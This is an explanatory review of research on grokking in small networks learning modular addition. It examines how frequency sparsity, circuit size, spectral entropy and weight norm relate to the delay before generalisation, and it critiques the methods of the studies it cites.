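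Nanda and colleagues report that the transformer doesn't use the key frequencies during memorisation, whereas the dominant frequencies were already visible in the small network at step 2,200. These findings can both be true, because Nanda and colleagues measured the effect on outputs, while He and colleagues looked at the weights. A frequency can be larger than the others in the weights and still be too weak to change an answer. The two networks also differ in architecture, modulus and amount of data, so they may not have developed in the same order.

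Restricted and excluded loss can be calculated only once the key frequencies are known, and Nanda and colleagues read these off the finished network. They mention an alternative that avoids this, which is to remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn and record the largest increase in loss. The resulting curves were broadly similar. This method would show growing dependence on *some* frequency during training, but identifying the final key frequencies early would require checking whether the same ones keep causing the largest increases.

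### Is a sparse set of waves necessary?

Nanda and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to track how unevenly the network's weights were distributed over frequencies. The coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few account for nearly all of the weights' strength. It rose slowly at first and then sharply during cleanup.

A network can add very accurately without a clean, sparse set of waves in its input weights. Of the three networks trained with dropout of half the neurons instead of weight decay, two reached a test loss below 0.00000001. One used six key frequencies and the other seven. The Gini coefficient for the weights that represent the input numbers was only about 0.25 in these two networks, compared with roughly 0.75 in most of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay. Weight decay therefore tends to produce the sparse pattern.

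The weight norm also changed differently in the two networks. In the main transformer run, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and faster during cleanup. In the small network, the average norm per neuron rose during the stage when test loss fell most. The two norms are not defined identically, but a rule such as "the network generalises while its weights shrink" would fit the transformer run and not the small network.

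### Separating neurons with false labels

The statistics are more convincing when researchers use them to choose which neurons to remove. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) did this in *To grok or not to grok*, in a network they had deliberately given wrong answers to learn.

In ordinary training, a rule and a list of memorised answers give the same answers on the training set, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two produced it. If some training labels are wrong, the two differ on those examples. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on half of all pairs and replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones. With p = 97, the modulus in their basic grokking run, that would be about 1,650 labels. No rule of addition can produce these random labels, so the network has to memorise them.

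Without any explicit regularisation, it did both jobs. It reproduced nearly all the false labels and still got nearly all the test pairs right. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPRs and one with low ones. (In this work, a neuron's IPR is the average for its two sets of input weights and its output weights.)

Doshi and colleagues then deleted neurons from the finished network. When they deleted those with the lowest IPRs first, the network stopped reproducing the false labels but still did well on the test set and the correct training labels. When they deleted those with the highest IPRs first, test accuracy fell while accuracy on the false labels stayed high. So in the finished network, the neurons with clean waves generalise and the others store the false labels. This is stronger evidence than a curve of average IPR, because it shows which abilities the network loses when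 each group is removed.

The result bears on amplification because it shows that memorising neurons don't necessarily stop a network from generalising. They remained in place, still reproducing the false labels, while test accuracy was close to 100%. When Doshi and colleagues added regularisation, test accuracy rose first and the network lost the false labels afterwards. Its training accuracy then fell to about 65%, because it gave the *true* answers to the mislabelled questions. We would expect the opposite order if a network had to remove its memorised answers before it could generalise. However, a network needs memorising neurons to fit false labels, whereas in ordinary grokking it can fit the training data without them once it has generalised.

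Second, the balance between the two groups can change without the waves becoming cleaner. More neurons ended up with high IPRs under weight decay or dropout, but the distribution of IPRs hardly changed under batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output. Instead, the network learned larger scaling factors for neurons with high IPRs and smaller ones for the rest. This is close to literal amplification, and it would barely change the average IPR.

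The pruning experiments used networks that had finished training, so they don't show whether the neurons that ended up with clean waves stood out at the start, or whether holding back their growth would have delayed generalisation.

### Does falling entropy forecast grokking?

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried both to forecast the jump and to delay it. Their main statistic describes the network's activity and doesn't use waves at all. They recorded the 128 values just before the transformer's final layer for 512 training examples, and measured how the variation in these values divides among independent directions. If direction i accounts for a share sᵢ of the variation, the spectral entropy is

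−(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + … + s₁₂₈ log s₁₂₈) / log 128.

It is 1 when the variation is equal in all directions and 0 when there is only one direction.

In ten runs of addition modulo 97, the network fitted its training data within about 500 steps and generalised at step 14,360 on average. Over that time its entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.609, equivalent to going from an even spread over 44 directions to an even spread over 19. The network's activity therefore became simpler throughout the long plateau in test accuracy.

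To connect this with frequencies, Truong and colleagues measured how closely each of the ten strongest directions followed its best-matching wave. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match rose from 0.115 at the start to about 0.25 by step 200, and to about 0.62 when the network generalised. The starting value is roughly what chance gives, because the best match among 96 waves will always be a little above zero. The later rise is real and is another sign of gradual progress that test accuracy doesn't show. The study also reports a correlation of −0.82 between entropy and this match, but that is less informative than it sounds, because any quantity that rises steadily during training will correlate strongly with one that falls steadily.

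The average entropy at the moment of generalisation was 0.609. Truong and colleagues describe this value as a critical threshold that every run crosses before it generalises, but because it is an average, some runs must have generalised above it. In a repeat with five seeds, three runs did so, at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. In all ten original runs, entropy did drop rapidly before generalisation, on average 1,020 steps earlier. On a different task, combining permutations of five objects, the same criterion detected a drop beforehand in only five of ten runs.

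Their forecast of the remaining time is

245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65 steps.

At an entropy of 0.70, for example, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before generalisation. It explains 54% of the variation in remaining time. The study reports an average error of about 4%, but measures it just before generalisation, when a forecast of "now" would be almost exactly right. The study also gives a more useful figure, a margin of about 6,000 steps either way for a single run. Entropy predicted the remaining time much better than the weight norm did, but the comparison left out the simplest predictor, the number of steps already completed.

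A fall in entropy is also not enough for generalisation. In a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but the network still got almost every test question wrong after 80,000 steps. Its activity had become simple but didn't match the waves needed for the task. Truong and colleagues suggest that attention helps a network learn these waves, though it isn't always necessary, because the networks of He and colleagues and of Doshi and colleagues learned them without it.

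### What happened when they interfered

Truong and colleagues also tried to stop the entropy from falling. At every training step, they replaced each example's internal representation with a mixture of 90% of its own values and 10% of another example's. The networks generalised about 5,000 steps later on average (p = 0.044). In a second version, they also rescaled the weights so that their norm followed the same path as in ordinary training. Of 30 networks, 28 generalised within 50,000 steps, and those 28 took about 8,300 steps longer than the original ten (p = 0.00005).

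The second version is more valuable because it shows that something other than the overall weight norm can change the delay. It is less clear that entropy is responsible. Mixing in another example's values also adds evidence for another answer, which makes the task harder regardless of the entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that side effects on the gradients could contribute to the delay, and they avoid calling the result fully causal. They also write that mixing keeps the entropy above its threshold. If so, crossing the threshold can't be necessary for generalisation, because all ten networks in the first version still generalised.

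Neither version isolates the waves. As with the parity neurons, a direct test of amplification would hold back the winners. It would cap the magnitudes of the dominant frequencies once the network has memorised its training data. It would also need a control run with a similar cap on the losing waves, because almost any constraint on the weights might slow training.

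## Does the generalising part have to be small?

No, a network can grok modular addition while almost every neuron contributes to the answer. Researchers have varied the share of a layer that it relies on from about 1% to nearly 100% by changing how they train the network. A small part can often give the right answers on its own, but that doesn't mean the network depends on a small part.

### Sparse in what?

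A network can be sparse in neurons, in weights or in frequencies, and one kind of sparsity doesn't imply another. If a neuron's input weights form a single cosine wave, the neuron is as sparse as possible in frequencies, but only about 6% of its weights are close to zero, meaning smaller in magnitude than a tenth of the wave's peak.

If we delete the smallest 60% of the weights in such a wave, the rest still have about 70% of the original magnitude at that frequency. A mask in a pruning experiment can therefore remove most of the weights and leave a working network, even if the original solution used nearly all of them.

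Frequencies also have to be counted both per neuron and across the whole network, because each neuron can specialise in one frequency while the network uses all of them.

### A vote among 512 neurons

The 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained on the complete addition table modulo 23 used all 11 frequencies. Its neurons had similar magnitudes, so none dominated the output. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases were spread almost evenly around the circle.

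To explain how these neurons work together, he and colleagues use a theory of neurons that square their input. They tested whether the theory applies to their network by replacing the ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring but fell to 3.6%, about what guessing would give, with cubing.

Suppose a squaring neuron has frequency k, phase φ and no phase misalignment. For the inputs a and b, it adds to the score of each candidate answer c an amount proportional to

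cos²(πk(a−b)/p) × [cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) + 2 cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) + cos(2πk(a+b+c)/p + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise, and their peaks depend on the neuron's phase φ, so a single neuron's output is biased. If we add up many neurons whose phases are evenly spread, the two noise terms cancel, while the first term keeps growing because it doesn't contain φ. He et al. call this majority voting.

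Their Proposition 4.2 gives the result when the neurons are "fully diversified", meaning that every frequency has the same number of neurons, N, all neurons have the same strength, s, and the phases within each frequency balance exactly. The score of answer c is then

(sN/2) × [−1 + (p/2)·1(c = a+b) + (p/4)·1(c = 2a) + (p/4)·1(c = 2b)],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true modulo p and 0 otherwise. In words, the network gives almost every answer the same low score, with a high peak at the correct sum and two false peaks, half as high, at twice each input. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, and leaving out the common factor sN/2, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The false peaks at 6 and 10 score 4.75, and the other 20 answers score −1.

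The false peaks come from the factor cos²(πk(a−b)/p), which makes a neuron's contribution larger for some pairs of inputs than for others. They are harmless if the neurons are strong enough, because the right answer leads by sNp/8, which grows with s.

### How many neurons does addition need?

All 512 neurons contribute, but the task needs far fewer. Phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough to cancel both noise terms, so three squaring neurons at a single frequency would give the highest score to the right answer for every pair of inputs.

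Such a tiny network would have a very small lead for some pairs. With p = 23 and k = 1, the factor in front of the brackets is 1 when the two inputs are equal but only 0.005 when they are 11 apart. The network would need enormous weights to assign high probability to all its answers. Other frequencies are weak on other pairs, so adding them increases the lead where it was smallest.

He and colleagues measured this benefit with the same kind of hand-built, 128-neuron predictors they had used when varying the spread of phases. This time they spread the phases evenly, fixed each neuron's strength and varied the number of frequencies.

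| Frequencies used | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All 11 | 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

These losses measure confidence rather than accuracy, since even the one-frequency predictor ranks the right answer first. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of extra frequencies. The single-neuron formula gives a loss of about 0.55 for 128 neurons at one frequency. The reported loss of 1.64 matches about 12 neurons, which is one frequency's share of the 128. If the predictors were built that way, those with fewer frequencies also had fewer neurons.

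Matching an exact target is more demanding than ranking the right answer first, but *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) shows that 4p hidden neurons are enough to reproduce the whole addition table exactly when p is odd. For p = 23, that is 92 neurons, still less than a fifth of the layer He and colleagues trained.

### A few frequencies or all of them?

In theory, a network can work with a few frequencies but benefits from using all of them. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) studies the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. It proves that, in a wide enough network with one hidden layer, the solution with the largest margin for a given size of weights uses every frequency, with one frequency per neuron. For two inputs modulo 23, "wide enough" means at least 88 neurons. In a test on sums of four numbers modulo 47, the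 2,944 neurons of a trained network were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a solution, worked out by hand, that also uses every frequency.

However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin is only proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, so doubling the modulus adds a fixed number of frequencies. Trained networks followed this pattern closely. This makes it less surprising that Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of its 56 frequencies.

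A network's design and training also affect how much it concentrates on a few frequencies. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained three networks on addition modulo 97 until they grokked. They then measured the share of the energy (total squared magnitude) of each network's number representations that was in its five strongest frequencies. If the energy were spread evenly, five frequencies would have about 10% of it.

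| Network | Energy in the top five frequencies | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 98.5% | 12,000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, GELU | 74.7% | 26,000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, ReLU | 75.6% | 80,000 |

A multilayer perceptron is a plain network of neuron layers without attention, and GELU is a smoother version of the ReLU. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention makes the transformer sparser. Their comparison can't establish this, because they trained the transformer with a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and a weight decay setting 5,000 times higher. They also analysed only one run of each network, and the transformer's top five frequencies include 0, which is a constant. Nanda and colleagues had already found that a transformer's frequencies are much less concentrated when dropout replaces weight decay, so regularisation could account for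 part of the difference.

The two perceptrons are more comparable. They ended up almost equally concentrated, yet one took three times as long to generalise, so the final degree of concentration doesn't determine the delay. They also shared two of their five strongest frequencies, 6 and 21. Two random sets of five frequencies would overlap that much only about 8% of the time. Both runs used the same random seed, so the shared frequencies may have had the same initial advantage in each.

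### Steering the size of a circuit

The most direct test of whether the generalising part has to be small is to change its size and see whether the network still generalises. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, did this for addition modulo 31. Their network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and they measured the size of the circuit in the first. For each neuron j, they took the norm aⱼ of its outgoing weights and calculated

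effective number of neurons = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₂₅₆)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₂₅₆²).

If ten neurons have equal norms and the rest have none, the result is 10. Four neurons with norms of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give a result of 3. Sager and colleagues also report this number as a share of the layer, which they call participation.

With Adam, a widely used optimiser, the trained network had about 154 effective neurons, and around 84 of the 256 were nearly unused. This concentration developed during the delay. Participation was still above 99% when the network had just fitted its training data, at about epoch 100. It had fallen to between 59% and 67% by the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and changed little after that. This timing is consistent with the network generalising because it narrows down to fewer neurons, but does not establish that it does.

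To find out, Sager and colleagues changed how training distributes "credit", their term for the learning signal each neuron receives, measured by the size of the gradient on its incoming weights. At every step, they rescaled these gradients to give all neurons equal credit, without changing the direction of any gradient.

The network still grokked, but with about 254 effective neurons out of 256. Training loss and the overall weight norm stayed within a few per cent of their usual values. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, though in a layer of 2,048 neurons both versions reached 99.8%. So concentration normally accompanies the delay in this network, but generalisation doesn't depend on it.

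Outgoing norms could be misleading, because a neuron with large outgoing weights may rarely be active. Sager and colleagues therefore also removed each neuron in turn and measured the effect on the score of the right answer. By this measure, participation still rose, from 42% to 80%, but the work is less evenly shared than it appears from the outgoing norms.

### Why some neurons drop out

The balance between credit and weight decay explains this. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so weights with small gradients still move by normal-sized steps. In these experiments, the weight decay term was added to the gradient before this division. If a neuron receives little credit, decay makes up most of the sum, and Adam takes normal-sized steps that mostly shrink the neuron's weights.

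Sager and colleagues confirmed this by leaving the gradients unchanged and rescaling only each neuron's weight decay to match its credit. Participation was again 99%. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's usual ratio of credit to decay, participation stayed at 57%.

The process partly resembles a lottery. A neuron's credit depends on its outgoing weights, so a neuron that is ahead tends to receive more credit and stay ahead. But a neuron doesn't need good starting weights to win. A circuit becomes concentrated when the same neurons keep receiving more credit, whichever neurons they are. In one control, Sager and colleagues assigned neurons unequal amounts of credit at random and kept the assignment fixed for the whole run. The circuit became about as concentrated as the imposed credit, and test accuracy stayed above 96%. When they reshuffled the credit at every step instead,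 the circuit remained spread out.

They also compared eight other optimisers with Adam. The delay here runs from fitting the training data to reaching 95% test accuracy.

| Optimiser | Effective neurons (of 256) | Delay in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| LARS | 157 | 500–650 |
| Lion | 137 | 650–700 |
| RMSProp | 120 | 1,200–1,350 |
| Adafactor | 133 | 1,200–1,350 |
| Adam | 152 | 1,300–1,550 |
| LAMB | 139 | 2,150–2,400 |
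| Nero | 252 | 4,450–7,000 |
| Muon | 134 | 7,450–7,800 |
| Shampoo | 142 | 12,200–13,100 |

Of the nine optimisers, only Nero, which rescales each neuron's gradient separately, produced a spread-out circuit. Sager and colleagues count this in favour of their explanation, but Nero was also the only one run without weight decay. By their own account, a neuron with little credit is much less likely to be eliminated when there is no decay to shrink it, so this comparison can't show whether the separate rescaling or the lack of weight decay mattered.

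Networks with circuits of similar size generalised after delays of anywhere from 500 to 13,100 epochs, and the delay for the spread-out Nero circuit fell in between. The optimisers differ in many other ways, so circuit size may still affect timing, but it clearly isn't the main influence.

The way an optimiser applies weight decay also affects comparisons between studies. He and colleagues used AdamW, which applies decay separately from the gradient. With AdamW, Sager and colleagues' network already had about 233 effective neurons without any intervention. This makes He and colleagues' finding that all 512 neurons take part less exceptional than it might seem next to the concentrated circuits in other work.

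### Spreading out a finished circuit

A circuit can also change size after the network has learned to add. Sager and colleagues trained a network with ordinary Adam until it grokked, then continued training with equal credit. Participation rose from about 60% to more than 95% within 300 epochs and then to 99%, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Copies that continued with ordinary Adam stayed at about 60% participation.

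The change also works in the other direction, but more slowly. When a spread-out network was switched back to ordinary Adam, its participation fell from 99% to 72% over 30,000 epochs and was still falling when the run ended.

Sager and colleagues describe all these networks as using the same algorithm. This is broadly true, since a sum of waves fitted to each network's outputs classified every unseen pair correctly. But the spread-out circuits relied on more frequencies. When each network was limited to its six strongest frequencies, the ordinary one kept 86% accuracy and the equalised one 69%.

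### Small enough to work

A network that spreads its computation over many neurons can still contain a small group that would generalise on its own. Sager and colleagues looked for such groups in layers of 2,048 neurons. They removed neurons either in order of outgoing weight, smallest first, or greedily, choosing at each step the neuron whose removal least harmed performance on the training data. The last two columns give the number of neurons left just before test accuracy fell below 95%.

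| Training | Effective neurons | Left by greedy pruning | Left by pruning the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam | 344 | 73 | 143 |
| Equal credit | 2,046 | 171 | 1,692 |
| Decayed gain | 18 | 18 | 18 |

("Decayed gain" means that each neuron has an extra scaling factor, which weight decay also shrinks.) In the equal-credit network, 171 neurons are enough, although nearly all 2,048 take part. The claim that the generalising part is small can therefore be true in the sense that a small part is enough, even if the network normally relies on a much larger part.

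Comparison with random deletion shows that such a group isn't necessarily special. In the 256-neuron networks, Sager and colleagues averaged test accuracy over deletions of up to 80% of the layer. In the ordinary network, accuracy averaged 95% when they kept the largest neurons and 68% when they deleted neurons at random, so the largest neurons mattered more. In the equal-credit network, the averages were 72% and 78%. Its largest neurons were no better than a random selection, as one would expect if the network works by majority vote.

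Sager and colleagues found that equal credit also spreads out circuits for sparse parity, although their networks generalised without a delay. The cores of six to eight neurons that Merrill and colleagues found may therefore partly reflect how they trained their networks, even though parity has a compact solution.

### Shrinking without a delay

*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares networks that grok with networks that learn steadily, on modular addition and on the Ising model of a magnet. Both kinds learned the same features, but the steady learners could sometimes tolerate more pruning. If networks grokked because they shrank to a small circuit, we would expect the grokked networks to be more compact and so to tolerate more pruning.

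A network can also generalise before its circuit becomes small. *MINAR* (2026) studies a network that learned the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths. The network generalised at almost the same time as it fitted its training data. Further training with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights then made its circuit sparser, so the small circuit can't have caused the earlier generalisation.

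The task sets a minimum size for the generalising part, which is very low for modular addition. How far a network ends up above that minimum depends mainly on its architecture, optimiser and regularisation. Small circuits are common under some popular settings, but a network can generalise without one.

Sparsity *within* neurons is more robust. In Sager and colleagues' networks, a neuron's strongest frequency accounted for an average of 67% of the energy in its input weights with ordinary Adam and 88% with equal credit. Each neuron became more specialised as the circuit spread over more neurons. For modular addition, the lottery-ticket explanation is therefore better supported if the ticket is a frequency inside a neuron than if it is a small set of neurons.

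## Does the size of the weights set the delay?

The size of the weights partly sets the delay. A network learning modular addition generalises much later if its overall weight norm stays above the usual level. But some networks grok while their norm is rising, so the delay can't simply be the time the weights take to shrink. The norm also seems to have little effect on which frequencies a network ends up using.

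### The right size of weights

The weight-norm explanation goes back to 2022, when Liu and colleagues measured how well networks perform at different weight norms. They kept the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every training step, and recorded the training and test loss at the end. The training loss was L-shaped when plotted against the norm, high where the weights were too small to fit the data and close to zero at every larger norm. The test loss was U-shaped, with low values only in a middle range they call the Goldilocks zone.

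Above this zone, a network can fit its training data without generalising. If its weights start out that large, it memorises quickly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and only weight decay still changes the weights. If decay removes a fraction γ of the norm at each step, shrinking from a starting norm w₀ to the zone's norm w_c takes about

ln(w₀/w_c) / γ steps.

With the usual γ of 0.001, a network that starts at eight times the right norm needs about 2,080 steps, and one that starts at twice the right norm needs about 690. If the decay is ten times weaker, both networks need ten times as many steps.

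Liu and colleagues tested the effect of weight size in a small network that learned to imitate another random network. When they doubled its initial weights, it didn't generalise without weight decay. It generalised late with weak decay and sooner with strong decay. When they halved the weights, it always generalised quickly. They also produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights and using only 1,000 training images. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. When they held the transformer's weight norm at 0.8 times its normal starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

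However, the simple formula can't explain the delay in modular addition. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied spent about 8,000 steps between memorising its training data and the drop in test loss. With nothing opposing it, weight decay would shrink the weights about 3,000-fold in that time, and the network would give every answer nearly the same score.

Liu and colleagues therefore add a second stage. The weights first shrink until shrinking further would raise the training loss. The network then drifts slowly along this boundary while its representation of the numbers improves, because a better representation can fit the same data with smaller weights. The later layers have to learn on the order of p² separate pairs with a random representation, but only about p cases with a good one. The total time is still inversely proportional to weight decay, but part of it now depends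 on how the features develop.

### A typical norm at the moment of grokking

If there is a right size, networks should generalise at about the same norm. Manir and Rupa found that the norm at grokking varied by 14.5% across five networks of the same width. Two of them, one with ReLU and one with GELU neurons, had almost identical norms at grokking even though they generalised at very different times. Manir and Rupa conclude that the generalising solution becomes accessible below a characteristic norm, and that the choice of neuron only affects how fast weight decay brings the norm down to that level.

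In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, an unreviewed preprint from June 2026, Truong and colleagues found an even more consistent weight norm at grokking. Their main network had one hidden layer of 256 GELU neurons and learned addition modulo 59. Its norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as they raised the share of pairs used for training from 30% to 65%. With a weight decay of 3, the norm stayed close to 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time to generalise changed sevenfold.

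The weight norm at which generalisation typically occurs rises with the modulus and falls as weight decay gets stronger. Reaching that norm need not cause generalisation. The norm falls steadily after memorisation, so any trigger that occurs at about the same time in each run will also occur at about the same norm.

### Holding the norm fixed

To test for causation, Truong and colleagues let the network memorise its training data and then clamped the norm. After each subsequent training step, they multiplied all the weight matrices by a common factor so that the norm equalled ρ times its usual value at grokking. With ρ = 1.15, for example, the norm stayed 15% above that value. Each run had the same starting weights and training data as its unclamped counterpart.

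The networks in this experiment generalised at every weight norm tested. The table gives the median number of steps, over 16 seeds, to reach 90% test accuracy at the lowest and highest of four learning rates.

| Held norm (ρ) | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

A few runs at ρ = 1.30 had not generalised when training stopped at step 30,000, so the median for the slowest setting may be slightly too low. If training had stopped at step 20,000, all the runs at that norm and the lower learning rate would have looked like permanent failures.

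Truong and colleagues summarise the results as a delay law:

time to generalise ∝ exp(αρ), with α about 7.5.

Raising the norm by 10% of its usual value therefore roughly doubles the time. Between ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.15, the law predicts that the time grows by a factor of exp(7.5 × 0.30) ≈ 9.5, and the measured factor at the lower learning rate is 9.0.

The preprint's abstract gives a factor of about 19 because it uses the wider range from ρ = 0.85 to 1.30, over which the time rises from 1,492 to 27,925 steps. The exponential law doesn't hold over that whole range, where it would give a factor of about 29. In a finer sweep of ten norms, the exponential fitted well up to ρ = 1.25, but the delay at 1.30 was about 30% shorter than it predicted.

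The law is also less regular at high learning rates. Under an exponential law, each equal increase in the norm should multiply the time by the same factor, but at a learning rate of 0.008 the time roughly doubles between ρ = 0.85 and 1.00, then grows more than sixfold between 1.00 and 1.15.

Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment with other moduli. The fitted exponent fell from 7.9 at p = 41 to 7.1 at p = 71. They consider this drift small enough to be noise and use a single value of 7.5, but four moduli are too few to rule out a real trend. At p = 31, a network held at ρ = 0.85 memorised its training data but didn't generalise within the allotted time, so a norm can also be too low.

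### What the clamp changes

The repeated rescaling doesn't cause the delay by itself, because networks clamped at ρ = 1.00 generalised at about the usual time.

A step of a given size turns a long weight vector through a smaller angle than a short one, so a high norm could act like a low learning rate. But this effect is too small to explain the longer delay. Going from ρ = 0.85 to 1.30 reduces the angle per step by about a third, while even an eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

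The norm is harder to separate from weight decay. Truong and colleagues accept that holding the norm low may speed up grokking in the same way as stronger decay. They argue that the delays at high norms are different, because no decay setting brings a freely trained network to norms of 63 to 71. But they only tried decay strengths from 1 to 8 for this comparison. Elsewhere in the preprint, a network with a strength of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the value they held at ρ = 1.15. If grokking time is inversely proportional to weight decay, as Liu and colleagues found, that network would take about 4,077/0.3 ≈ 13,600 steps. The clamped network took 13,426. Weak decay and a high clamp may therefore delay grokking for the same reason. That would fit the idea that weight decay acts through the norm, but it would also mean that ordinary training can reach the state the clamp creates.

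The network also generalises when the clamp holds the total norm fixed, so the norm doesn't need to fall after memorisation. Weight decay and the clamp each rescale all the weight matrices by a common factor, so the clamp almost exactly cancels the uniform shrinking from decay. The network can still redistribute the fixed total among its weights, so the neurons or frequencies that matter can grow while others shrink.

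Truong and colleagues don't derive the exponential law from theory. The delay may arise partly because the norm sets the size of the network's outputs. Their network multiplies by three weight matrices in sequence, so making all of them 15% larger makes the outputs roughly 1.15³ ≈ 1.5 times larger. The memorised answers become more confident, so less training error remains to push the network towards a better solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because the optimiser largely compensates for small gradients by scaling up its steps.

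### Why one rescaling has little effect

Changing the norm of the weights once, after memorisation, makes little difference to the delay. Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm at grokking and then let training continue normally. The median time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. When they held the norm fixed instead, the time varied 7.3-fold over the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15.

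After a single change to the size of the weights, the norm soon returns to its usual path. If the weights are 30% too large, weight decay alone removes the excess in about 260 steps, while the network needs roughly 4,000 to generalise. If they are too small, the training loss pushes them back up. The change therefore alters the norm for only a small part of the delay, whereas the clamp alters it throughout.

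When Truong and colleagues made the initial weights smaller and left the norm free to change during training, the norm again returned to its usual level and the network generalised at about the usual time. This return to the usual norm may also be why the norm-matched dense networks in the pruning experiments still grokked late.

### LayerNorm and parity

The norm can control the timing in this way only if it affects what the network computes. Many transformers use LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. Doubling the weights that feed into it barely changes its output, so the total norm is a poor guide to the size of the network's outputs.

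In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total weight norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the last weight matrix, which comes after the final LayerNorm and still sets the size of the outputs, varied by only 3 to 5%. But holding that matrix above its usual norm at most doubled the delay, and clamping weights earlier in the network had a similar effect.

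Removing LayerNorm restored the delay law and made it much steeper. The median time rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15, an exponent of about 15. The exponent of 7.5 therefore applies to one kind of network rather than to grokking in general.

On sparse parity, the norm at grokking barely changed with the learning rate but depended on the amount of training data. Weaker or stronger weight decay could reproduce any effect of the clamp. Truong and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that parity has many generalising solutions of different sizes, while modular addition has essentially one, tied to a particular scale. Their measurement at a decay strength of 0.3 suggests that weak decay also leads to high norms in modular addition, so the two tasks may differ less than they think.

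### Swapping magnitudes and directions

A network's weights can be written as one long list of numbers, or vector. Its magnitude is the weight norm, and its direction is the pattern of relative weights. Truong's July 2026 preprint, *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, separates the two by mixing training runs.

Truong trained small transformers from different seeds on addition and multiplication modulo 59, and saved their weights before they generalised. For two runs A and B, he made one hybrid with the direction of A's weights and the magnitude of B's, and another with the reverse, then continued training both. To see which solution each hybrid learned, he compared the strengths of the frequencies in its number representations with those in the finished networks A and B.

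In all 40 hybrids, the final frequencies were closer to those of the run that had supplied the direction. The hybrids came from 20 independent pairs, each used both ways round, so they are not 40 independent tests. Turning A's weights by the same angle in a random direction didn't make the result resemble B. B's direction therefore carried information about the solution that B would have learned.

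The method almost guarantees the other half of the finding, that magnitude carries no such information. A frequency's lead over the others is part of the direction of the weights, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the phases and the ratios between frequencies unchanged. If frequency 5 is twice as strong as frequency 8 in run A, it is still twice as strong after A's weights are rescaled to B's magnitude.

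Before test accuracy jumped, the direction of the weights already favoured particular frequencies, and it still favoured them at a different norm. This is evidence that the frequencies are chosen early, but it doesn't show that the bias existed at initialisation.

To find out how much of B's direction was needed, Truong moved from A's direction to B's in small steps while keeping A's magnitude. On average, more than 80% of the change in outcome occurred within a single quarter of the path. This looks like competition, in which a small shift in the balance can change which side wins.

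The switch came earlier when A had a high norm. For addition, it came after 24 to 30% of the turn towards B in high-norm networks and after 64 to 89% in low-norm ones. Truong takes this to mean that a high norm makes the solution easier to overwrite. But the high-norm networks were also further from generalising, so the switch may have come earlier because their features were less developed. Separating these explanations would require changing A's norm without changing its stage of training.

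Magnitude had a modest effect on the delay. A hybrid with A's direction and B's magnitude had a delay about 30% of the way from A's to B's. The clamp had a much stronger effect, but the two results are compatible because Truong swapped the magnitudes only once and then let them change freely.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, reports a network that grokked while its weight norm kept rising, which is evidence that grokking does not require falling weights. He used Liu and colleagues' handwritten-digit set-up, with initial weights eight times larger than normal, and added a small term to the loss that rewarded larger weights.

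Truong and colleagues cite Golechha's experiment as grokking without weight decay, but Golechha lists a weight decay of 0.01 for it. The result is still a direct counterexample to the claim that the weight norm has to fall. He didn't hold the norm at several levels and compare the delays, so the norm may still affect timing. In his second task, classifying film reviews, the norm fell during grokking.

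Other networks have grokked without weight decay. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi found this for modular addition and subtraction in *When Data Falls Short* (2025), where the weight norm rose throughout training. Liu and colleagues had already seen a delayed drop in test loss without weight decay in a network that predicted a property of molecules. They attributed it to implicit regularisation, the tendency of gradient descent itself to favour some solutions over others.

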